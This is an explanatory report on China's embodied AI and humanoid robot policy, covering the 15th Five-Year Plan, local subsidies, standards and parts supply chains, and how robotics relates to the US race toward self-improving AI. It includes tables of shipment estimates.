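# Embodied AI in China's Industrial Planning and the Race for Advanced AI

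## What embodied AI is and what it would mean for it to divert China from the race

Embodied AI, also called physical AI or embodied intelligence (具身智能 in Chinese), is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. Factories have used robots for decades, but developers are now connecting robots to the kind of AI model that powers chatbots, hoping to build machines that can handle tasks nobody programmed in advance. China's government has named the field a priority in its 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026–2030.

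Many leading American developers expect the race for advanced AI to depend on software models that help build better software models. If they are right, China's effort on robots could distract it from the race that matters. Whether it does depends partly on the meaning of a few terms that writers on the subject often conflate.

### One factory, four kinds of system

*Embodied AI*, a paper by Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defines the term by what a system can do. An embodied system takes in sight, sound or touch, decides how to respond, acts, and learns from the result. The body can take any shape, so a four-legged robot and a self-driving car both qualify. The Chinese researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He define the term similarly but emphasize interaction between the agent and its environment. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) adopt their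 definition in *China's Embodied AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They add that Chinese writers also apply the term to agents in simulated worlds, so a Chinese project on embodiment need not involve a robot.

The home appliance maker Midea, a large company, has a washing-machine plant in Jingzhou, central China. The plant has examples of most of the things people confuse with embodied AI. According to Newsgd's *Midea's AI agent factory sets new standard in manufacturing*, robotic arms, humanoid robots and autonomous machines work there under one central AI system.

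Industrial robots, such as robotic arms, are programmable machines, usually fixed in place, that do one job like assembly or sorting. China made 556,000 of them in 2025, compared with 12,800 humanoids, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Most industrial robots now in Chinese factories do not count as embodied AI, because they repeat a set movement and do not work out what to do.

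A humanoid robot is one with a roughly human shape, whatever its degree of autonomy. Midea's humanoid, Miro, rolls on wheels, and Caixin's *Midea Unveils Groundbreaking AI Factory* (2025) shows it carrying a washing-machine tub to an inspection station, which a robot could do with a good deal of judgment or almost none. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer give the example of humanoids that sit at a reception desk and wave at visitors. The dancing and kickboxing robots in company videos seldom act on their own either, as MERICS points out. They follow a script, or a person controls them remotely (teleoperation).

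A software agent is a program with no body that pursues a goal through a series of steps in digital systems, with little or no human help. Dou (2025), in *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification*, counts 14 such agents at Jingzhou, covering 38 areas of work that include energy, quality control and maintenance. An agent can reschedule a delivery by changing an entry in a computer, but a person or machine still has to move the part.

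The nearest thing to embodied AI at Jingzhou may be the mobile robots that, according to Caixin, steer around obstacles in real time. A more ambitious case dates from March 2025, when a team of humanoids from the Shenzhen company UBTech lifted boxes, assembled car parts and checked quality at a factory of the electric-car maker Zeekr. These humanoids were embodied AI at least to a degree, though how far is open to dispute. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer present them as a coordinated team doing a wide range of tasks, while MERICS describes UBTech's factory robots as prototypes on trial in limited functions and cites the company's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

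Researchers are aiming well beyond this. Hannas and colleagues imagine a car plant where mobile robots build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck. The robots recognise each model as it arrives, change position when needed and share what they learn. In November 2025, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer judged that neither China nor the West had built a fully autonomous system. They treat embodied AI as a spectrum with no sharp threshold. A Chinese standards document from October 2024 takes the same approach, grading embodied systems in stages up to G5, which is artificial general intelligence.

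The Zeekr robots ran on a model based on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model released two months earlier. Developers usually build robot models this way, using a language model to handle instructions and reasoning and adding modules for vision and movement. The best-known type, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. This bears directly on the question of diversion because robots get some of their ability from the language models they supposedly compete with.

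### The race as American labs describe it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. During training, it estimates what comes next at each point in a very large body of writing. The training procedure compares each estimate with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can answer questions, translate and write code. Developers then use further training to improve particular skills, such as reasoning through a problem. ChatGPT and Claude are products of this kind, and current versions also handle images.

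All of this uses compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Compute limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can do and how many copies of the finished model it can run at once.

Several American companies say their goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* defines this as systems that match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. Wang Yequan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Sun Aixin, a computer scientist in Singapore, report a widely held view that embodied AI is either an essential route to AGI or part of its definition. A system that could do every office job but no household chores might therefore count as AGI in the United States but not in China.

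Recursive self-improvement is what makes the software race urgent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says that nobody has reached that point and that it is not inevitable, but reports that its model Claude already does much of the work. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. In May 2025, its model made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

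Deciding what to work on is harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. On another set of moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the comparisons. So people still have to choose the goal, though the gap is narrower than a year earlier.

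OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern needs supervision, and humans intervened at least once in over half of its successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI also warns that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

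The prospect of self-improving AI gives countries a reason to race. Once AI systems do the research, the number of researchers depends on how many copies the available chips can run. The lab with more chips improves its model faster, and the better model speeds up the next round, so a small lead grows. According to Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the thinking in San Francisco and Washington is that whoever starts this loop first wins. Anthropic drew the policy conclusion in a May 2026 paper with two scenarios for 2028, arguing that access to advanced chips is the critical bottleneck and that democracies must defend their lead in it, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports.

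ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven assumptions in the paper, beginning with the idea that transformative AI will arrive within two years and that only actions taken in that time can decide the race.

The American picture also includes robots, but at a later stage. Anthropic expects that robotics "might quickly follow recursive intelligence", with rising returns and falling costs. In that case, the country that won on software would soon have the better robots as well. Anthropic also cautions in the same essay that self-improving AI would not immediately change how industrial production works. Any judgment of the Chinese strategy depends heavily on how quickly robotics would follow.

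### Three questions inside one

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer wrote that Washington and most of Silicon Valley concentrate on scaling up language models and digital applications, while Beijing is betting that true dominance in AI will come from systems that act on their own in the physical world.

The contrast between an American focus on language models and a Chinese focus on embodied AI is one of emphasis, and the paper that draws it includes qualifications. Tesla and the start-up Figure AI are investing heavily in robots in the United States, and the Chinese leadership still treats language models as an important complement to embodied AI. Qian adds that almost all of China's leading model developers are working hard on coding agents, which American labs see as the start of self-improvement. One of these developers, MiniMax, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed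 code.

Diversion here means that China's robotics effort leaves its software models weaker than they would otherwise be. Heavy investment in robots does not establish this, and neither does a Chinese lag in software, since American limits on chip exports could cause a lag on their own. Qian describes, but does not share, the milder view that China's work on robots is irrelevant if automated research decides everything. Irrelevant work may not weaken the software models.

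The United States has also been accused of distraction. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the retired general Jack Shanahan have criticized it for focusing narrowly on AGI at the expense of practical uses, and researchers at CSET agree with them on that point. A claim that a country has been diverted must specify what it was diverted from, and it involves three separate questions.

One question is whether robots take money, chips and people away from language models. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan (about $13 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times the amount a year earlier, according to Arab News' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*. Embodied AI may not divert many chips, because many teams can train a vision-language-action model on a few dozen, as the chip developer Zhang Jianzhong says in Yicai's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five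 Years, Experts Say*.

Another question is whether Chinese leaders and scientists expect advanced AI to arise in a different way. If they think general intelligence requires contact with the physical world, the work on robots is their attempt at AGI, and they would not see it as a diversion. But leaders and scientists may not agree. Qian suspects that the state backs embodied AI mainly because the workforce is shrinking, while a number of prominent scientists want machines that learn and improve through their bodies.

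Putting AI into machines may be a separate contest, which China could win whatever happens in software. Factories, suppliers and data from working robots build up slowly, so a country that has them may keep an advantage even if a rival has the better model. That advantage could be brief if Anthropic is right about how soon robotics will follow. The German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* puts the United States ahead on language models and China ahead in building the base for physical AI, but predicts that whichever country combines the two will make the decisive gains.

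The answers can vary independently. China might pay a real price in software and still come out ahead in robots, or pay no price and gain little. Four positions recur in the debate, and some of them are compatible:

- Diversion: robots absorb money, chips and talent that Chinese language models need, and so set China back in the race that will decide the rest.
- Complement: China pursues practical AI and AGI together and by several routes, language models among them, so that work on robots adds to the software effort, which is the view at CSET.
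- Hedge: because export controls and smaller budgets keep Chinese companies from matching American compute, they compete where compute counts for less, an explanation that Brookings offers for part of the strategy.
- Separate contest: "AI in steel", as Marina Zhang (2026) calls it in distinction to "AI in the cloud", is the next arena of competition between the great powers, and China is industrialising for it at speed.

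## From national plan to local money: how the policy works

Qian suspects that the Chinese state backs robots mainly because the workforce is shrinking. There is some support for this in official documents, which mention an ageing population alongside slow growth and weak demand. The central government names a priority, and provinces, cities and even city districts write their own plans and provide much of the funding. This helps explain why China has so many robot companies and why some officials already worry that there are too many.

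### Why the leadership wants robots at work

Since becoming Party leader in 2012, Xi Jinping has called for digital technology to serve the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and essential services. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer trace the idea partly to the 2008 financial crisis, which a Party research institute saw as a warning against relying too much on finance and online platforms. Embodied AI suits this outlook because it applies advances in software to factory work. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer think the leadership probably decided the time was right when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The release may explain the emphasis in speeches from 2025 on, but it doesn't explain the origin of the policy, because the industry ministry had published guidance on humanoids more than a year earlier.

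In its *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), which set out priorities for the new Five-Year Plan, the Party leadership wrote that "effective demand is insufficient", that jobs and incomes were under considerable pressure and that demographic change was creating new problems. Robots could help with some of these problems more than others. According to a 2024 report co-written by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, they could do dangerous or unpleasant jobs that employers struggle to fill, and help care for old people.

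But robots increase what factories can produce, and the Party's complaint is that people buy too little. Robots may also take people's jobs. MERICS cites estimates that they could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs, at a time when youth unemployment is around 17%. In a 2025 document, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, invites citizens to think of AI as empowering workers instead of replacing them.

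A further motive is leverage over foreign buyers. If China became the main supplier of machines that do physical work, other countries could depend on it more than they have on Chinese 5G equipment or solar panels. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer count this among Beijing's goals and point to China's new programmes for sharing AI with other countries. Those programmes currently promote AI applications in general, and in their view embodied AI will use the same channels only once it matures. The evidence for this motive is weaker than for the domestic ones.

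### How embodied AI reached the Five-Year Plan

The city of Beijing acted before the national ministries. In May 2023 it named embodied intelligence as one of several new paths for general AI, according to a timeline by Hannas and colleagues. That November the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) elaborated on its guidance on humanoid robots. It listed a robot "brain" based on large AI models as the first technology, so national policy tied humanoids to large models early on.

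On 5 March 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the Government Work Report, the yearly statement of priorities to the national legislature. It included embodied intelligence for the first time, alongside biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. The city of Beijing had already published a full action plan on 28 February. Shenzhen published its own on 3 March, as He Junru (2025) reported in *Shenzhen Releases 18 Measures for Embodied Intelligent Robots*. Local officials may have known that the report would include embodied intelligence, but these cities also had robot companies to promote.

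In October 2025 the Fourth Plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, made embodied AI a target for faster development. The legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan the following March. The plan's main text lists embodied AI among six "industries of the future". It also has its own entry, item 02, in Box 3, a list of ten new industries.

That entry is one sentence long. As translated in the Six Degrees of Robotics newsletter article *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy*, it says China will "coordinate the layout of embodied intelligence training grounds", which are sites where robots practise tasks to produce data. China will also develop "integrated big-brain/small-brain embodied models and algorithms". In Chinese robotics, the big brain is the software that interprets a scene and plans what to do, and the small brain, or cerebellum, is the software that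 controls movement. The rest of the entry covers training that combines simulation with real practice, work on key components, and faster commercialisation of humanoids and other robots.

The entry contains no sum, quantity or deadline, so the newsletter goes too far in calling this "the language of procurement". In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, describes the plan as long on aspirations and short on specifics. The China analyst Paul Triolo notes there that the plan also promises to "explore" AGI. Ministries and local governments have to supply the quantities.

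### From the plan to a purchase order

To act on Box 3's call for faster commercialisation of humanoids, MIIT and the regulator of centrally owned state companies launched a campaign in June 2026 to deploy humanoids and other embodied systems in real settings. Ten provinces and province-level cities must each choose at least 20 sites, and participating central state companies at least ten each, according to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*. The sites include factory workstations, warehouses, shops, hospitals and emergency posts.

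At each site, the organisation that needs the work done (the user) forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider, suppliers and research institutes. The user opens its workplace, sets measurable goals and supplies data on how the job works. The robot maker adapts its machine to the job, and the partners agree on who will own the intellectual property. The user or an outside tester then measures the robot's success rate, efficiency, safety and cost. If the robot passes, local governments and state companies are supposed to deploy it there and at similar sites.

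The reporting form for the campaign, *Work Plan for Real-World Training of Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence (Template)*, contains a worked example. Workers at a factory plug test cables into finished battery packs, and the plugs carry several hundred volts. To take over this task, a humanoid must identify the parts correctly at least 98% of the time, position the plug to within half a millimetre, complete each cycle within 15 seconds and succeed 99% of the time. The consortium aims to have ten robots at work by November 2026.

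The campaign's overall goal is less firm than English-language coverage has made it sound. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) gives it as more than 100 uses and 10,000 deployed robots by the end of the year. The Chinese text of MIIT's *2026 Campaign for Real-World Training of Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* (2026) does call for more than 100 high-value uses, but it calls only for the *capacity* to deploy robots on a ten-thousand-unit scale, which could mean far fewer at work by December. If every site took ten robots, as in the worked example, the minimum of 200 provincial sites would use 2,000. State companies and copies of successful projects would have to account for the rest of the 10,000.

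Trivium describes the campaign as a response to a chicken-and-egg problem. Robots need experience in the field to improve, but few customers want to be the test case, so the state recruits the first customers. Wei Kai of CAICT expects quick orders for robots, which would also speed up the switch to Chinese-made motors, reducers and sensors, according to *Economic Information Daily*'s *Two Agencies Launch Real-World Training Campaign* (2026). The newspaper adds that the campaign encourages "humanoid robots as a service", where a customer leases a robot or pays for its work instead of buying it.

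The notice sets aside no central budget. Provinces and state companies are to support the work through special funds and awards, and good performers get preference in later policies, standards and projects. The money itself is found at the city level.

Shanghai's action plan dates from August 2025, seven months before the Five-Year Plan. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan of Shanghai Municipality for the Development of the Embodied Intelligence Industry* (2025) opens by citing the central decisions it carries out, including AI Plus, the national programme for spreading AI through industry, services and government. By 2027 the city wants to attract 100 leading companies, launch 100 uses and promote 100 competitive products. It also wants core output above 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), according to the city government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025).

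Shanghai's plan offers up to 50 million yuan for work on key technologies such as motion control and operating systems, as Huanqiu reports in *Shanghai Accelerates the Development of Embodied Intelligence* (2025). Companies that sell or lease embodied robots can receive up to 5% of the contract value, capped at 5 million yuan, according to the city's summary, *The Implementation Plan for the Development of Shanghai's Tailored Intelligent Industry* (2025). Shanghai's embodied AI fund also raised 560 million yuan at its first closing.

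One level down, the district of Minhang issued its own measures in February 2026 to implement the city's plan. The Minhang District Economic Commission's *Policy Measures to Advance Innovation in the Embodied Intelligence Industry* (2026) cover nearly every cost a robot company might have:

- 30% of spending on research into core parts, up to 30 million yuan, once the product is on sale
- 30% of the cost of buying or renting compute, up to 5 million yuan a year
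- 30% of the price of innovative robots, up to 3 million yuan per buyer
- half the interest on a loan for up to one year, and the full cost of the loan guarantee

To claim the purchase subsidy, a buyer must choose a product from a company it has no ties to, develop it further and use it successfully. MERICS puts the average price of a Chinese humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. At 400,000 yuan, a Minhang factory could claim back 120,000 yuan per robot and would reach the cap after 25 robots. The subsidy could help pay for a trial but would make little difference to a large plant's finances.

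Beijing's E-Town industrial zone has gone further and organised the demand itself. In February 2025 it announced that it would open up orders for about 10,000 embodied robots, worth nearly 5 billion yuan, in 2025 and 2026. The robots are for use in places such as factories, parks, hospitals and housing estates, and for power-line inspection. Although the zone promotes humanoids heavily, *Beijing E-Town Will Be Able to Mass-Produce 10,000 Embodied Robots by 2027* (Qingyun, 2025) reports that only a little over 1,000 of the robots were to be humanoids.

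The largest sums are the hardest to connect to robots because the funds also cover other technologies. At the end of 2025 the central government launched a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund to draw other investors into young companies. Together with three regional funds, it is to direct 1 trillion yuan into robotics and other emerging technologies over 20 years. The technology news site ijiwei reports that the city of Beijing has a 100 billion yuan fund with a 15-year life for AI, robotics and other future industries.

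Spread evenly over its term, the national programme comes to 50 billion yuan a year across all the fields it covers. Embodied AI companies alone raised nearly twice that in the first half of 2026, though some of their money may have come from state funds. Bank credit may matter too. Triolo notes in DigiChina's collection that some large banks were aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies.

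### Standards as a policy tool

Technical standards cost the government little but can shape a market. If robot makers agree on connectors and data formats, a factory can combine parts from different suppliers. Common tests let buyers compare robots without relying on promotional videos, and the body that writes the tests influences which companies pass.

MIIT set up a committee for humanoid and embodied AI standards in December 2025, and by March 2026 China had its first national standard system covering humanoids from research to recycling, according to Six Degrees of Robotics. In August the ministry asked for comments on a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies applying them. The planned standards include grades of capability, as Xinhua reports in *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The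 draft defines humanoids as machines that can autonomously perform complex tasks. A strict reading would exclude many humanoids on show today, which follow scripts or have a human operator.

Identity codes connect standards with the rest of the policy. In June 2026 the standards committee launched a platform in E-Town that can give every humanoid a unique identity for its whole life, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Under the notice for the June campaign, participants had to improve how they manage robot "ID cards", and the August draft proposed common coding rules. Such codes help trace faulty robots and could also help officials check that subsidised robots are actually at work.

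On 2 December 2026 MIIT proposed nine mandatory standards, one of them on ethics. A robot would have to signal continuously while switched on that it is a robot. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The ethics standard would also bar designs that encourage emotional dependence and require the permanent deletion of all data when a robot is scrapped. The other eight standards cover matters such as electrical and mechanical safety.

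The ministry has so far asked only whether it should start writing these rules, and each project has 18 months for drafting, as N1 reports in *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026). Even with prompt approval, the ethics draft may not be ready until the middle of 2028. The main drafters include UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, three of the leading humanoid makers. They know the machines best, but they also have an interest in requirements that their own products can meet and smaller rivals' products cannot. MERICS suggests that the standards committee may reduce the number of companies in the industry, and some officials might welcome that.

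### Where the chain breaks

About 150 Chinese companies make humanoid robots, by the NDRC's count. In November 2025 the agency warned publicly that overcrowding could create excess capacity and leave too little money for research. MERICS links the problem to "involution" (内卷), the Chinese term for competition so intense that nobody earns much, and reports that many humanoid makers are losing money in a price war.

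Local plans add to the crowding because their targets are so similar. Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, has drafted a plan that closely resembles the city of Beijing's, according to *Policy Support Puts Robots in the Fast Lane* in *China Electronics News*.

| Place | Industry size by 2027 | Other targets for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | 100 billion yuan | 100 key technologies, 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products, 100 large-scale uses |
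| Shenzhen | over 100 billion yuan | 1,200 companies, 50 uses on a billion-yuan scale |
| Anhui (draft) | 100 billion yuan | 100 key technologies, 50 flagship products, 80 demonstration uses |
| Shanghai | over 50 billion yuan | 100 companies, 100 products, 100 uses |

Each government measures its industry differently, so the totals cannot be added up to a national figure. Despite their similar numbers, local governments also specialise to some extent. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer find that the city of Beijing, home of the chip designer Cambricon, emphasises chips, while Shanghai concentrates on core hardware such as sensors. Guangdong and Zhejiang, where UBTech and Unitree are based, favour complete humanoids, and Hubei focuses on smart vehicles. Still, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that without detailed guidance from the central government, provinces may duplicate each other's work and misallocate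 money.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium writes in DigiChina's collection that local governments have raced in recent years to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether anybody needed them. The new Five-Year Plan calls for officials to "coordinate the layout" of computing infrastructure, and Box 3 uses the same phrase for robot training grounds. An MIIT official quoted in Cui Shuang's *2026 Real-World Training Campaign Launched* (2026) says shared sites will prevent duplicate construction and waste.

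Under the June notice, provinces must also choose different kinds of sites, avoid clustering, and plan how to exit projects that become technologically obsolete. But all ten provinces have the same quota and fill it from the same list of sectors, and those that report the best results get preference in later projects. Local officials therefore have good reasons to copy what worked in neighboring provinces.

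Another weakness is that the policy relies on funding from local governments, many of which are short of money because the property slump has cut their income from land sales. In Minhang, the district pays 80% of the subsidies and its towns pay 20%. Caps on each subsidy limit the damage if a company fails, but they also mean rich places can offer more than poor ones. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer note that the regions leading on embodied AI are traditionally among China's wealthiest.

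Production is also outpacing the demand that officials have arranged. Global Times cites an MIIT official as saying that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and would probably pass 100,000 for the year. The June campaign aims at capacity for around 10,000 units, including four-legged robots. Unless private and foreign buyers take the rest, makers will compete for a small number of state-backed orders.

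### The electric-car precedent

China has been through this before with electric vehicles, when provinces competed to build up their own carmakers and ended up with enormous waste and too many factories. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe the waste but also credit the competition with technical advances and with helping to produce a world-leading industry. MERICS similarly describes how many state-backed Chinese makers, facing a single leading Western company, Tesla, first learned to build cheap cars and gradually caught up in technology. Trivium thinks humanoids could follow the same path and build a lead that would be hard to close.

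The electric car industry's success did not end its excesses. *China Information News* (2026) reports that in July 2026 MIIT called in the main carmakers and told them to resist "irrational competition", improve testing and look for safety defects. If the robot industry follows the electric car model, it will probably go through this stage too.

The comparison with electric cars is strongest for hardware. Carmakers such as XPeng already make humanoids, and robots use many of the same batteries, sensors and motors, so carmakers can draw on their existing skills and suppliers. The comparison is weaker on demand. Electric cars entered a market where millions of people already bought cars, and they had to match petrol models on price and range. Humanoids have no such market yet, and in factories they are still much less efficient than people. The state may have to remain the main customer for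 longer than it did with cars.

The technical obstacle may also be different. Analysts at Haitong International, quoted in *Economic Information Daily*, say that humanoid sales are now limited mainly by the robots' ability to understand their surroundings, make decisions and handle new situations, rather than by mechanical performance. Competition between carmakers made batteries and car bodies cheaper. Competition between robot makers could do the same for robot bodies, where China is already strong, and still leave the robots unable to do enough useful work. The June campaign is meant to avoid this by using factories to improve the software as well as to sell the machines.

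## Parts, prices and production: why China can build robots cheaply

Chinese robot makers can buy most of a humanoid's parts from companies that already produce them for electric cars and consumer electronics. Making these parts probably takes very few resources away from China's software developers, because developing language models doesn't require motor factories. However, China still depends largely on Japan and Europe for a few precision components.

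### Inside a humanoid

Actuators, the parts that move the joints, account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's components, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Sensors account for another 10 to 20%. Most of the rest goes on the onboard computer and control electronics, the battery and the frame.

An actuator starts with an electric motor, which spins fast but with little force. A reducer, a compact gearbox, slows the rotation and multiplies the force, which is enough for a joint that turns, such as a shoulder. In joints that work better with a push or a pull, a screw converts the rotation into straight-line movement by moving a nut along its thread. In a ball screw, small steel balls roll between the screw and the nut to reduce friction, so the joint can stop exactly where it should.

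Japanese companies have long experience with these parts. Humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050* lists Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and Nidec among the suppliers of precision actuators. Chinese competitors include Leadshine, Zhaowei and Inovance, which make motors, drives or small gears. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley's 'Humanoid 100' list* (2025) reports that all three are on Morgan Stanley's 2025 list of 100 humanoid companies. China is also strong in the rare-earth magnets inside the motors.

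Humanoids use cameras and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light. RoboSense, another Shenzhen company on the list, makes lidar for cars. XPeng's humanoid, Iron, navigates with sensors and algorithms from the company's self-driving work, according to MERICS, and the carmaker GAC's GoMate runs on batteries derived from electric cars. Force sensors, usually in the wrists and fingertips, measure how hard the robot is pressing.

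Robot hands are difficult to build because they pack many small actuators and sensors into very little space. A Chinese industry ranking cited by MERICS puts American companies ahead of Chinese ones in hands and computing modules. Many Chinese humanoids use onboard computers from the American chip company Nvidia. The same ranking gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C for motors, reducers, screws and sensors.

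### Why the parts cost less

Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for one humanoid cost about $46,000 in 2025 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them, according to the investment newsletter Trader Joe (2026), in *Humanoid Buy #2*. If McKinsey's estimate of the actuators' share of parts costs holds in both cases, the actuators would cost $18,000 to $28,000 from Chinese suppliers and $52,000 to $78,000 from others. A more exact pair of figures attributed to Morgan Stanley, $22,000 and $58,000, fits those ranges, but the bank's public summary of its research, *Humanoids* (2025), gives no separate cost for actuators.

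Much of the gap probably comes from volume. A supplier that makes millions of battery cells or camera modules for cars has already paid for its machines and learned to waste less material, so a robot maker can order a few thousand more at close to the carmakers' price. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* attributes China's large share of capacity for several humanoid parts to this overlap with electric cars. Consumer electronics suppliers offer a similar advantage in circuit boards, cameras and small motors. A robot maker in Shenzhen can get a modified part from a supplier in the same city and try it within days.

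The savings are smaller for parts that no other industry buys in bulk. McKinsey finds that suppliers of many of the most critical and costly components are only beginning to prepare for large-scale production. MERICS reports that even Chinese-made components are still expensive.

MERICS, drawing on Morgan Stanley's list, writes that China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. That figure is probably too high. The Shenzhen government counts only 37 Chinese companies among the 100 on the list. China Internet Watch's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* repeats the 63% but puts China's share at 45% in physical components, which it describes as the country's strongest area. A count of companies is also a poor guide to who makes the most difficult parts.

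The prices of finished robots are better evidence. MERICS puts Unitree's G1 at around €11,650, compared with an estimated €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and over €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. The comparison favors the G1 because it is only about the height of a child, but Unitree also earns money at these prices. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) gives its average selling price as about $25,000 and its gross margin as roughly 60%, which implies that a robot costs Unitree about $10,000 to make. That is far below Morgan Stanley's $46,000 figure, presumably because Unitree mostly sells small models.

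Morgan Stanley wrote in 2025 that there were few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors and batteries, and that nearly every robot developer in the world needed critical components from China and other parts of Asia. Tesla has also extended Optimus's supply chain across China, according to Trader Joe. An American company with better software may still need Chinese parts for its robots.

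### How many humanoids?

MERICS's figure of 12,800 Chinese humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total, is at the low end of the available counts. The research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 worldwide (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026), and Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). The market researcher IDC counted around 18,000 (CGTN, *China leads the global humanoid robot rise in 2025*, 2026). Interact Analysis, which counts production instead of shipments, found over 20,000 (Wiley Industry News, *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly*, 2026).

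The gap widened in 2026. Smart Analytics Global has the lowest count of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of the year, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The Committee of 100, a Chinese industry body, has the highest, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Counterpoint Research's count falls in between, in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), as do the IDC and Frost & Sullivan counts reported in UDN's *Mainland Humanoid Robot Shipments Take 78% of World Total* (2026).

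| Who counted | Humanoids, first half of 2026 | Chinese share | AgiBot alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 worldwide | 97% | about 8,400 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide | – | about 9,700 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide | about 78% | over 8,600 |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 worldwide | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 from China | 97% | – |

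Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. Counterpoint includes Galbot, which sells a two-armed robot on wheels. Size matters even more. Only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, by IDC's count. Bumi, a 98-centimetre robot that chats with children and teaches them programming, sold thousands of units online between April and late August, according to Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026). Leju, fifth in Counterpoint's ranking, shipped only 650 robots in the half-year, so either most of Bumi's sales came after June or Counterpoint leaves it out.

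Shipment estimates also differ in which robots they include. Morgan Stanley counts only sales to outside customers (The Next Web, 2026), which leaves out prototypes and robots that a maker uses in its own plants. A production figure would include both.

*China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026) reports that Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, told a press conference on 19 October that production had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June. That figure could cover the first half of 2026 alone or be a running total that includes earlier years. Chinese companies shipped about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, according to an industry alliance cited by the trade site CNMRA. Adding IDC's figure of about 19,000 for China in the first half of 2026 brings the total to about 40,000.

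The Committee of 100 says that shipments in the half-year alone topped 40,000. For that to be right, companies outside Counterpoint's top five would have to have shipped roughly 20,000 robots, and by Counterpoint's ranking none of those companies shipped more than 650. This is possible with so many makers in China, especially if toys count, but the lower estimates look more reliable for robots that could do a job.

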